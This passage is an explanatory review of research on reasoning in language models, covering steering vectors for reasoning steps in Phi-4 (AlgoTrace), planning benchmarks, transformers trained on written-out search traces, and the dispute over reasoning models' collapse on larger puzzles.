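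4. Count how often each cluster follows each of the others, and group those that tend to follow one another.
5. Compute a vector for a chosen cluster, inject it while Phi-4 solves a problem, and count whether the matching behaviour becomes more common.

Some of the labels describe steps a programmer would recognise. One cluster is active where a solution gives the closest city. Others are active just before a new route or the calculation of its length, or during comparisons and checks.

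For the last step, Lippl and colleagues adapted the function-vector method. They selected the 35 of Phi-4's 1,600 attention heads that best pass on simple tasks, then computed

primitive vector = average output of the 35 heads over all tokens in the cluster

using 100 solutions from each model. Many steering vectors are differences between two conditions, but this one is a plain average. It therefore also contains whatever these heads output throughout a solution, whichever step the model is on.

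The team fitted the clusters to only five solutions per model and task. Each solution has roughly 500 to 6,000 tokens, so this still gives thousands of vectors. Using 25 or 50 solutions, or 100 clusters instead of 50, hardly changed which solutions the analysis rated as similar. The clusters are therefore fairly stable, but this could be because they follow the format of the text.

Recurring categories of reasoning steps can be found from text alone, without activations. In *ReasonOps*, Lee and Queen (2026) clustered the first three tokens of sentences from 12 reasoning models and found seven common moves, including backtracking and proposing a hypothesis.

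One cluster suggests that the activations provide information beyond the tokens. It is active mostly on the total length of a route, but not on every total, and a comparison or check often follows the totals where it is active. The tokens alone suggest that it represents a sum, but Lippl and colleagues guessed that it prompts the model to check its work. They could then test this guess by injecting the vector.

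They also found that most transitions stay within one group of clusters, such as those for writing a route or adding up distances, and that later parts of a solution cycle through these groups. They describe this as a hierarchy of steps. The method partly guarantees such a result, because it groups clusters that follow one another. A route written as "0 → 5 → 4" also alternates between cities and arrows regardless of how the model chose the cities.

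### Six cities

One of the travelling salesperson problems in AlgoTrace gives these distances between six cities:

| | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 | City 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City 0 | 44 | 45 | 45 | 42 | 37 |
| City 1 | | 36 | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| City 2 | | | 32 | 38 | 42 |
| City 3 | | | | 46 | 31 |
| City 4 | | | | | 26 |

The nearest-neighbour rule starts at city 0 and goes to city 5, which is 37 away. From there the nearest unvisited city is 4, then 1, then 3. Only city 2 remains, and the route returns from it to city 0. The length of 0-5-4-1-3-2-0 is

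37 + 26 + 28 + 27 + 32 + 45 = 195

There are 60 round trips, not counting reversals. Checking them all shows that the shortest has length 195 and the next best, 0-4-5-1-3-2-0, has length 201. Exhaustive search and the nearest-neighbour rule therefore give the same answer, so you can't tell from a correct answer which method the model used.

Starting from city 1 would distinguish the nearest-neighbour route from the shortest round trip. The nearest-neighbour rule would give 1-3-5-4-2-0-1, with a length of 211, while the shortest trip would still be 195, because a loop has the same length wherever it starts. A model that answers 211 is probably using the rule, and one that answers 195 has done more than apply it.

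The reasoning trace can also help, because the methods try routes in different orders. An exhaustive search that takes the cities in numerical order begins with 0-1-2-3-4-5-0, whose length is 221. One solution that Lippl and colleagues quote includes this route, with the sum written as "44 (0 to 1) + 36 (1 to 2)" and so on. Another lists the distances one by one, as in "0→5 = 37", before adding them.

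To write "44" in the first format, the model has to find the next connection in the route and look up its distance in a single forward pass. In the second format, it has already written the connection and only has to look up the distance. One cluster is active before the distances in the first format but not in the second. This is some evidence that the clusters reflect the computation a token requires, although the difference could also come from how the two formats look.

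### How the two models solve problems

To compare solutions, Lippl and colleagues computed the share of tokens that belong to each cluster. They call the resulting list of 50 shares an algorithmic fingerprint. If a cluster's share is f in one set of solutions and g in another, it contributes

(f − g)² / (f + g)

to the difference between them. A cluster with 6% of the tokens in one set and 2% in the other contributes 0.02.

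On six-city problems, Phi-4 either tried to go through all the routes or guessed one and did not try to improve it. Phi-4-Reasoning was more consistent. It tended to start with the nearest-neighbour route from city 0, then changed the order of some cities and compared the results. Its later routes were less similar to the nearest-neighbour route than its early ones.

Phi-4 also used the nearest-neighbour step, however, so fine-tuning did not create it. With 13 cities there are about 240 million round trips, too many to write out, and both models used the step more than they did with fewer cities. At that size, several nearest-neighbour clusters were more common in Phi-4's solutions than in Phi-4-Reasoning's, while Phi-4-Reasoning used more of its text to compare and adjust routes.

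The models also differed on 3-SAT, where Phi-4 tended to set a variable to true or false and work out the consequences, while Phi-4-Reasoning more often assumed an entire condition was true and worked from there. On the room puzzles, a cluster for planning and carrying out breadth-first search was more common in Phi-4. Phi-4-Reasoning wrote more text restating the instructions or planning the final answer.

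All of these comparisons use activations from Phi-4, even for solutions that Phi-4-Reasoning wrote. They therefore show differences in how Phi-4 represents the two models' texts. They don't locate a change inside Phi-4-Reasoning, and we can't tell from the breadth-first cluster whether either model searches during a forward pass.

### Injecting a step

To test whether the vectors cause the steps, Lippl and colleagues injected six of the vectors while Phi-4 worked on travelling salesperson problems. They first added randomly generated routes to the model's response so that it had something to measure and compare. They then counted six behaviours using programs that extracted the routes and sums and counted words associated with verification and comparison.

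The table shows how much each behaviour changed when the team injected a vector meant to cause it. All percentages are relative to Phi-4 without injection. For example, if 20% of its routes had followed the nearest-neighbour rule, an increase of 56.1% would bring the share to about 31%. For the two behaviours measured in tokens, a negative number means the step came earlier.

| Behaviour | Best layer and strength | Best setting minus late injection | Vector rebuilt from its top tokens | Layer 17, strength 1.25 |
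|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nearest-neighbour routes | +56.1% | +33.2% | +21.1% | +0.7% |
| Number of different routes | +143.9% | +73.9% | +62.0% | +58.4% |
| Tokens before the first distance sum | −86.5% | −44.8% | −71.9% | −85.9% |
| Tokens before the final answer | −81.5% | −63.5% | −16.2% | −60.5% |
| Verification words | +706.5% | +516.3% | +71.7% | −26.1% |
| Comparison words | +1,103.7% | +1,059.8% | +2,458.5% | +30.5% |

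The figures in the first column are large partly because the team tried six layers and several strengths, then took the largest effect for each combination of vector and behaviour. With so many attempts, even a vector unrelated to a behaviour will probably seem to increase it at some setting. All six vectors, including the one for producing a final answer, increased the share of nearest-neighbour routes at some setting.

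But this selection gave every vector the same advantage, and for each of the six behaviours the largest effect still came from a vector with a matching role. That would be unlikely if the vectors were unrelated to the steps. The rise in nearest-neighbour routes also didn't come from writing fewer routes of other kinds, since the number of different routes fell by only 4.2% at that setting.

Subtracting a vector can have the opposite effect to adding it. When Lippl and colleagues subtracted the vector for computing distances, Phi-4 became less likely to compute them. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports the same pattern in two other reasoning models, where adding vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples made these behaviours more common, and subtracting the vectors made them less common.

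### One setting for every vector

The nearest-neighbour result nearly disappears when the layer and strength are fixed. At layer 17 with a strength of 1.25, the nearest-neighbour vector increased the share of nearest-neighbour routes by 0.7%, while the vectors for comparing and verifying increased it by 8.9% and 5.8%. Lippl and colleagues say that the nearest-neighbour step is easier to induce in slightly earlier layers, and that different steps may belong in different layers.

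This is plausible, since the effects of other reasoning vectors also depend on the layer. In *CoT Vectors* (2025), vectors extracted from reasoning traces improved two models' accuracy by an average of 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points, but accuracy averaged over all layers was lower than accuracy without a vector. If a step works in only one layer, researchers should choose that layer on one set of problems and measure the effect on another. Otherwise they can't tell whether the step really depends on that layer or the result was luck.

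At the fixed setting, none of the six vectors increased the number of verification words in Lippl and colleagues' figures. This is a second failure, in addition to that of the nearest-neighbour vector, which they describe as the only one that fails. The vectors for writing routes, computing distances and giving a final answer are much more robust.

### Steps or favourite words?

A vector could also increase a behaviour just by making certain words more likely. If it raised the score of "shorter", for instance, the model would seem to make more comparisons even if its method had not changed. Lippl and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

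In one control, they injected each vector at the end of the residual stream, where it changes token scores but no later layer can process it. They then subtracted this effect from the effect of injecting it earlier. Late injection alone increased the share of nearest-neighbour routes by about 23% and the number of routes by 70% (the difference between the first two columns of the table). Favouring certain tokens can therefore account for up to half of these effects. The rest seems to require the layers between the two injection points.

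In the other control, Lippl and colleagues took the 100 tokens that each vector favours most and injected a new vector built to favour them to the same degree. The rebuilt vector kept most of the effect on distance sums but only a tenth of the effect on verification words. For comparison words, it had more than twice the effect of the original. They accept that the top tokens explain the effect on comparison words, but conclude that most of the vectors contain more than a preference for their top tokens.

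A model that writes comparison words twelve times as often has not necessarily compared more routes. For final answers, the team added a stricter measure that counts only correctly formatted answers containing a valid route. The vector still made such answers come 62.1% earlier, so it doesn't merely make Phi-4 write the opening tag of an answer.

Two similar studies support the view that a reasoning vector can do more than favour certain words. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector from a base model that causes backtracking in the model's reasoning-tuned version. The vector doesn't favour words associated with backtracking, and vectors from later layers that do favour such words work less well. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a vector for detecting errors with the model's input vector for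 the word "wrong". The input vector had only small and inconsistent effects.

### When one step crowds out the others

A step in an algorithm has to give way to the next one. Lippl and colleagues tested how the vectors affect other steps by injecting each at the setting that worked best for its own behaviour:

| Vector | Nearest-neighbour share | Different routes | Tokens before first sum | Comparison words |
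|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | +56.1% | −4.2% | −34.9% | −22.0% |
| Generate a route | −41.4% | +143.9% | −76.0% | −82.9% |
| Compute a distance | −100.0% | −100.0% | −86.5% | +79.3% |
| Compare or verify | −100.0% | −95.5% | +266.4% | +1,103.7% |

Some of the side effects follow the usual order of steps. The nearest-neighbour vector makes the model compute a distance sooner, which makes sense because a new route needs measuring, but the vector for computing distances does not lead back to nearest-neighbour routes. The researchers suggest that vectors may overlap because the model has learned to use these steps in a particular sequence.

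That could explain why one step brings on another, but not why some vectors almost completely stop the model from writing routes. A simpler explanation is that the team injected the vector at every token the model wrote, and this constant push towards one step may have kept the model from moving on. Injecting a vector briefly and then removing it would be a better test of whether the step fits into a longer procedure.

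Lippl and colleagues do not report whether any of the vectors helped Phi-4 find shorter routes. Producing nearest-neighbour routes more often is not necessarily an improvement, as the 211 route from city 1 shows. In the experiments that started from the prompt alone, the model could write only 500 tokens, often too few for a complete answer.

They also report no comparison with random vectors of the same length. The other primitive vectors partly serve as controls, because a general disturbance would not give the matching vector the largest effect on every behaviour. But these vectors all come from the same heads and similar text. Random vectors would show how much an arbitrary disturbance of that size changes these behaviours.

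### What adding two vectors can do

AlgoTrace also tested whether adding vectors combines the steps they stand for. In one task, the model receives two paths and rewards for several nodes, and has to name the path's end node with the highest reward:

```
path 1: B-O-Q-D-A    rewards: A 65, Y 75
path 2: C-W-V        rewards: V 15, Y 45
```

The answer is A because it has a higher reward than V, the other end node. Node Y has the highest reward, but it is not on either path.

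Lippl and colleagues extracted one vector from the task of finding the last node of a path and another from the task of finding the higher of two rewards. Llama-3 8B could solve a task combining the two only when the prompt contained examples. Adding either vector improved its performance without examples, and adding their sum brought it almost to the level it reached with examples. The same method worked in some but not all of the other models tested, which included Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning and several Qwen models. The researchers suggest that models may combine steps in different ways.

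In the successful case, the model could be applying two conditions at once instead of first finding the end nodes and then comparing their rewards. Suppose the vector for end nodes raises the scores of A and V, and the vector for rewards raises the scores of Y and A, which have large rewards. Only A gets a higher score from both vectors, so it has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

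Adding vectors can't express the order of steps, because a + b equals b + a. The vector for "write a route, then measure it" would be the same as the one for "measure a route, then write it". Adding the same vector twice doubles its strength but doesn't represent repeating the step. So no sum of primitive vectors would specify backward chaining in a deep tree.

The order of steps in Phi-4's solutions must therefore come from something else, such as the text written so far or the way later layers respond to that text. The transitions between clusters describe this order but do not explain what produces it. Unlike a sum, a path through activation space can represent order. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses such paths to interpret, predict and control reasoning. Lippl and colleagues tested only linear combinations and leave more complex interactions to future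 work.

### Moving vectors between tasks

The most convincing evidence that a primitive vector has a specific effect comes from transferring vectors between tasks. Lippl and colleagues used short question-and-answer prompts to extract vectors for naming the first and last node of a path. After Phi-4 had written a route partway through a travelling salesperson solution, they injected one of the vectors and let the model write 20 more tokens.

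The first-node vector made Phi-4 mention the first city of the route significantly more often (p < 10⁻⁶), but the last-node vector did not (p = 0.74). Only the last-node vector significantly increased mentions of the last city. Both vectors come from the same heads and similar prompts, so a general disturbance can't explain their different effects. The operation is tiny, however, and the model can mention a city without using it in the solution.

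Transfer from mathematics is more ambitious but less specific. The team injected four vectors from AIME solutions at layer 17, with a strength of 1, while Phi-4 solved travelling salesperson problems:

| Vector from mathematics | Increase in nearest-neighbour share | Increase in number of different routes |
|---|---|---|
| Solve an equation | 3.7% | 1.13 |
| Verify | 6.2% | 1.29 |
| Plan the final answer | 2.8% | 1.18 |
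| Spatial reasoning | 6.1% | 0.97 |

All the increases were statistically significant, and they were not inflated by choosing the best result, because the setting was fixed. Phi-4-Reasoning also writes more nearest-neighbour routes than Phi-4, so Lippl and colleagues see the results as support for their account of fine-tuning. If mathematics and route-finding share primitives, a model fine-tuned on one could get better at the other.

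But all four vectors changed Phi-4's behaviour in the same direction. Checking a result might well lead a model to try another route, but solving an equation has no obvious connection with visiting the nearest city. The team says a primitive transfers if its vector increases the behaviour associated with that primitive in the new task, yet the vector for solving equations increased a behaviour associated with a different primitive.

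This may be because each vector is an average with nothing subtracted, so all four could share a component that represents careful problem-solving or simply long mathematical text. That component might make Phi-4 write in a style closer to Phi-4-Reasoning's. Testing a vector averaged over unrelated text, such as recipes, would help show whether the effect has anything to do with reasoning steps.

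### A similar test with random vectors

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of AlgoTrace. The closest comparison is *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), which steered base models with vectors for reasoning steps and used a reasoning model to decide when to apply them. The version revised for ICML 2026 measured whether steering improved the answers and included random vectors as a control.

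They also began with clusters, but averaged the activations over each sentence and sorted the averages into only 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they trained a vector that moved the base model's next-token predictions towards those of the reasoning model. As the base model wrote a solution, they used the reasoning model to find the tokens where the two models' predictions differed and to choose which category's vector to apply there. A small trained network set the vector's strength.

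The outcome depended on how the reasoning model was trained. Steering closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics accuracy in the four pairs whose reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% in the four pairs whose reasoning model was distilled, meaning trained to imitate another model's written solutions. The earlier result of up to 91% therefore doesn't apply to reasoning models in general.

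For two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, Venhoff and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Share of the accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|
| Full method | About 77% for both pairs |
| Random category | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random positions in the text | −8% and 28% |

A negative number means the model did worse than with no steering. Random vectors lowered performance, so the improvement depends on the direction of the vectors and not just on disturbing the model. AlgoTrace lacks this kind of evidence for its travelling salesperson results.

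In other respects, AlgoTrace is the stricter test, because its vectors are averages of Phi-4's activations. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to imitate a better model, and a trained vector might improve the predictions without corresponding to a step the base model would take by itself.

Microsoft trained Phi-4-Reasoning on solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, so it counts as a distilled model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation changes the reasoning steps, although they acknowledge that their method might just be worse at finding vectors for distilled models. If they are right, injecting Phi-4's existing steps would reproduce only part of what Phi-4-Reasoning learned. This is compatible with AlgoTrace, which shows that vectors can make Phi-4's text resemble Phi-4-Reasoning's in some respects but doesn't show that they make its answers as good.

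### Reasons to doubt the labels

Other studies from 2026 suggest that researchers should be careful when they name a vector or feature after a reasoning step. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines features that seem to be active during reasoning. Inserting certain tokens into other text was enough to activate many of them. For 248 features that passed this check, a language model looked for counterexamples, and the study classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

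AlgoTrace's clusters have not been tested with a search for counterexamples like this one. But AlgoTrace also tests what a vector causes, while the sparse autoencoder study tests what makes a feature active. A vector could be useful for inducing a step even if its cluster sometimes includes unrelated text.

Such text may weaken the vector, though. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that keywords do not reliably mark where a reasoning behaviour begins, and that averaging over false matches dilutes the vector. Selecting tokens more accurately and removing information about the particular question together clearly improved results on a mathematics benchmark. AlgoTrace selects tokens by cluster instead of by keyword, but it too averages over every token in the cluster, which might be one reason its nearest-neighbour vector is so sensitive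 to the setting.

A vector can also improve a model's answers without improving its reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) discusses models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In almost all of their errors, the models answered "entailment" when the right answer was "contradiction", so a vector computed from their successes and failures mainly captured a preference for one label. Such a vector can correct many answers on contradictions, but it causes errors where "entailment" is right.

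For the six-city problem, a similar shortcut would be a vector that favours the token "5" after "0". It would produce more routes that begin like the nearest-neighbour route, but it would fail if the cities were renumbered, so renumbering them would be an easy way to test for this shortcut.

### From a set of steps to a grammar

Even if every label were correct, a model would still need some way to choose the next step. *RealControlBench* (2026) describes RISER, a method that builds a library of reasoning vectors and trains a small, separate router to combine them for each input, rewarding it for success on the task. This is a practical way to use the vectors, but the router's choices may differ from those the model would make on its own.

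It is also unclear how much different kinds of reasoning have in common. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the vectors for different types of logical reasoning were almost perpendicular. The paper contrasts this with the view in cognitive science that deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation) share a set of operations. But perpendicular vectors could still trigger some of the same operations in later layers if each vector acts as a label for a task, as function vectors seem to.

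Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, build a general theory on the findings of AlgoTrace, of which Momennejad is also an author. They start with a finite set of primitives, P, and a set of operators for combining them, C. The closure, L(P, C), contains everything that can be built from the primitives by applying the operators repeatedly. Momennejad and Raileanu propose training models to predict the next primitive instead of only the next token, and hope that models would then learn steps they can reuse in unfamiliar problems.

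Their operators include sequencing, branching and recurrence, which would let a few primitives generate an unlimited number of procedures. AlgoTrace provides evidence for several candidate primitives and, in some models, for adding two of them together. Sequences and cycles appear in the text, but AlgoTrace has not isolated anything inside Phi-4 that makes it choose between two steps or repeat one until a condition holds.

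## Search written out in the model's reasoning text

A reasoning trace has an order, unlike a sum of vectors, so a reader can compare its steps with those of a textbook search. For example, a model may write that it is trying one branch, then that the branch is a dead end and it is going back. The comparison is worth making only if models can solve planning problems, and until 2024 most researchers who tested them concluded that they couldn't.

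### Planning benchmarks since 2023

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced the PlanBench benchmark in 2023. Its problems come from classical planning, in which a program receives a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, its best-known domain, a hand moves blocks one at a time between towers. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early language models performed near chance on standard domains and failed completely when meaningless names replaced the usual ones. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves and should propose plans for an external program to check.

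Renaming the terms in a puzzle is a useful test because it leaves the rules and the solutions unchanged. It doesn't affect a program that searches, but a model that recalls solutions to familiar puzzles loses the wording that prompts its recall. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) reports that two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, solved 35.5% and 54.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, respectively, but none of the renamed ones.

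Newer models have overturned the general conclusion. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and theirs have up to 477. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table gives the number of problems solved:

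| Model or planner | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. It still takes far less computation to run, since classical planners need one processor core and typically solve a problem within seconds.

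Random names don't rule out recall entirely. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, for example identifying the box-pushing game Sokoban from its grid. But with random names it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, so recognition can't be the main reason it did so well.

A drop in success after renaming is ambiguous too. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, fell from 67.5% to 40% because it wrote more malformed or impossible actions. The new names may have kept it from recalling familiar solutions, or it may have followed the same procedure and made more mistakes with unfamiliar symbols.

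The strongest models of late 2026 make few outright errors on some puzzles. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) asked seven models for the shortest solution, without tools or feedback. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 all scored 100% for execution and coordination, but their plans were on average about 8, 10 and 13 moves too long. A complete breadth-first search carried out without mistakes would always find a shortest plan, so these models are not doing that.

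The ability also seems to come mainly from the model rather than the software around it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found that performance varied more between models than between prompting strategies or agent designs.

### Checking a trace against the plan

In Blocksworld, the finished plan can help identify the procedure that produced it. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tests Gemini 3 Pro on problems that resemble Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs. The table is the centre, each tower is a branch, and the model has to use a shuffled list of facts to work out which tower holds the block it needs.

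One problem has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Removing a block takes two actions (unstack it, put it down), and so does the final move, so the shortest plan has

2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions

In the summary of its reasoning, Gemini listed the blocks above each target and then planned to remove them from the top. Corrêa and colleagues describe a different strategy in Gemini's traces, putting every block on the table and building the goal from there. On this problem, that strategy would remove 44 blocks and take 90 actions. A 22-action plan would therefore be good evidence that the model removed only the blocks in the way, whatever its trace contained.

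Bohnet and colleagues also found that successful plans used about 47 reasoning tokens per action, which they see as evidence that the model simulates the actions one by one. However, a model that drafts its plan a few times before answering would show the same proportion, because a longer plan takes more tokens to write. Google's interface provides only summaries of the reasoning, so the full trace isn't available to check which of these the model does.

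Neither strategy involves much search, because once the model has identified which blocks are in the way, it has no alternatives to compare. This helps explain how Gemini solved problems with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA, a classical planner that searches without this shortcut, had difficulty at about 25. When each tower held two goal blocks and the shortcut worked less well, Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but only 10% optimally. Even in the easier version it solved only 21% optimally, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of near-perfect optimality.

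### Training models to write a search

Researchers can control what a trace contains by training a model on the records of a known algorithm. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond A\** with Searchformer, a transformer for mazes and Sokoban. In *Stream of Search*, from the same year, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained models on searches written out as text.

Searchformer's training data came from A*, an algorithm that explores promising cells first. For every cell it has discovered, A* computes

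f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h estimates the number still to go. In a maze, h is usually the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. A* then explores the cell with the lowest f. With the start at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), a trace might begin:

```
create 1 3 c0 c3
close  1 3 c0 c3
create 1 4 c1 c2
close  1 4 c1 c2
create 1 5 c2 c1
```

"Create" adds a cell to the list of candidates and "close" explores it. The numbers are the cell's coordinates, g and h.

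Searchformer receives the whole maze in its prompt. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a transformer can search a tree that it can't see in full beforehand. The model starts at the top of the tree. At each step it picks a node that it has seen but not visited, and the environment returns the nodes below it and a noisy estimate of the rewards in that direction. One tree has 126 nodes below the top, eight of them with rewards, and the model gets 50 steps.

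The team trained small transformers to imitate several named strategies. The simplest picks an available node at random. A greedy strategy picks a node whose parent had the highest estimate. The most sophisticated, UCT, walks down from the top and at each level takes the branch with the highest value of

average estimate + c × √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

The second term favours branches that the search has visited less often. Suppose c is 1 and the parent has had ten visits. A branch that averages 0.6 over eight visits scores 1.14, and one that averages 0.4 over two visits scores 1.47, so UCT tries the second.

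Kim and colleagues proved that three layers are enough for the random and greedy strategies, and 12 for UCT. Their trained transformers, with eight layers, closely matched each strategy on six measures of performance, such as how often they found the largest reward. The team then checked the individual choices by comparing the strategy's probability p for each next node with the model's probability q:

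difference = Σ p × ln(p / q)

This difference is zero if the model and the strategy always agree. If a strategy picks either of two equally good branches half the time and the model picks the left one 90% of the time, the difference is 0.51, although both may find the reward equally often. A model can therefore match an algorithm's results without making the same decisions. The differences were much larger for the strategies that walk down from the top than for the others. Kim and colleagues point out that the training traces recorded only the node chosen, not the walk that led to it, and that the order of some visits hardly matters.

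Pretrained language models did poorly at this kind of search. Qwen3-8B did about as well as picking nodes at random, and worse with its reasoning mode on. In a separate task, the model had to navigate from one academic paper to another through a network of papers. Training it on UCT-controlled searches by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its success rate from 26% to 50%. When an external UCT program chose the steps, the success rate was 29% without this training and 55% with it. Much of the gain therefore came from training, which may have taught the model to judge papers better as well as to search.

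### Right answers after the wrong search

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested in *Beyond Semantics* whether a model trained on A* traces solves mazes by running A* in its text. They trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. A program replayed each trace the models wrote and rejected it at the first impossible operation, such as exploring a wall. In the trace above, creating (2, 5) straight after closing (1, 4) would be invalid, because the two cells aren't neighbours.

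The team also trained models on swapped traces. Each maze came with its own correct path, but with the A* trace of a different maze. They ran the experiment with two kinds of maze, one without loops and one with randomly scattered walls, and tested each model on new mazes of the same kind:

| Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, path only | 10.0% | No traces |
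| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% |

Some models also did better on unfamiliar mazes when trained on swapped traces instead of correct ones. On cave-like mazes, the random-wall model was right 95.4% of the time after training on swapped traces and 62.1% after training on correct ones.

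The invalid traces of the normally trained models are weaker evidence than they seem, because a single error makes a whole trace invalid, though it can still record most of a genuine search. In the hardest test of a model trained on loop-free mazes, the A* traces had 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only 51.8% of the model's correct answers followed a valid trace. A trace of that length contains about 850 operations, so an error rate of one in 1,300 operations would be enough to produce this figure.

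The swapped traces are a more serious problem for reading an algorithm off the text. They describe a search of some other maze, so the search that found the path must have happened elsewhere. Yet the models needed to write something, since training on paths alone gave only 10%. Extra tokens may give a model more room to compute in its activations, as the blank tokens do in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the tokens add to the prompt in a way that brings the problem closer to the training data. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

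The experiment also doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. The two kinds of training may teach different methods, and the team changed the training data, not the trace a finished model was using. The experiment does show that a good answer after a plausible trace isn't enough to conclude that the trace produced the answer.

Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between answer accuracy and trace validity. Valmeekam and colleagues took the random-wall model trained on correct traces and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces among its correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Large reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers, though they start with far more knowledge of language. The team also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on correct and swapped traces, with largely similar results.

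Trace length is also an unreliable guide. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, the rank correlation between the length of its traces and the length of A*'s was 0.98 on loop-free mazes but 0.02 on random-wall mazes. Gemini's steady rate of 47 tokens per action might likewise hold only for familiar kinds of problems.

### The dispute over puzzle collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models did not cope with larger versions of the same puzzle, though one might expect a model to do so if it carries out an algorithm in its text. The Apple team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes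 at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

Beyond a certain size, accuracy on every puzzle fell to almost zero. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped with the Tower of Hanoi or a checker-jumping puzzle. If the models had failed because they couldn't find the algorithm, supplying it should have helped a lot.

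Critics replied that the tests measured something other than reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they knew the algorithm, but not that they could execute it themselves.

Another puzzle, River Crossing, included impossible cases. In it, N pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that the puzzle is solvable exactly when k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. With a boat for three, it is unsolvable for six or more pairs.

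Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and the models typically made their first error around move 40, long before they ran out of tokens. In River Crossing, most models failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

Early errors don't show that a model lacks the algorithm, however. Suppose that it follows the right procedure but gets each move right only 99% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

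| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This looks like a collapse, and giving the model an algorithm it already follows wouldn't prevent it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a more detailed version of this idea on ten disks with shuffled labels, so a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as the models had to write more moves, and the curve fitted what would be expected if small random errors accumulated.

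Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one source of such errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, and its accuracy still collapsed. But a model can make slips without random sampling, so this doesn't exclude accumulated errors. The River Crossing results are better evidence for their view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves. Accumulated slips would explain such an early failure only if the error rate were very high, so the model probably had trouble choosing the moves. The researchers suggest that the puzzle may be rare in training data.

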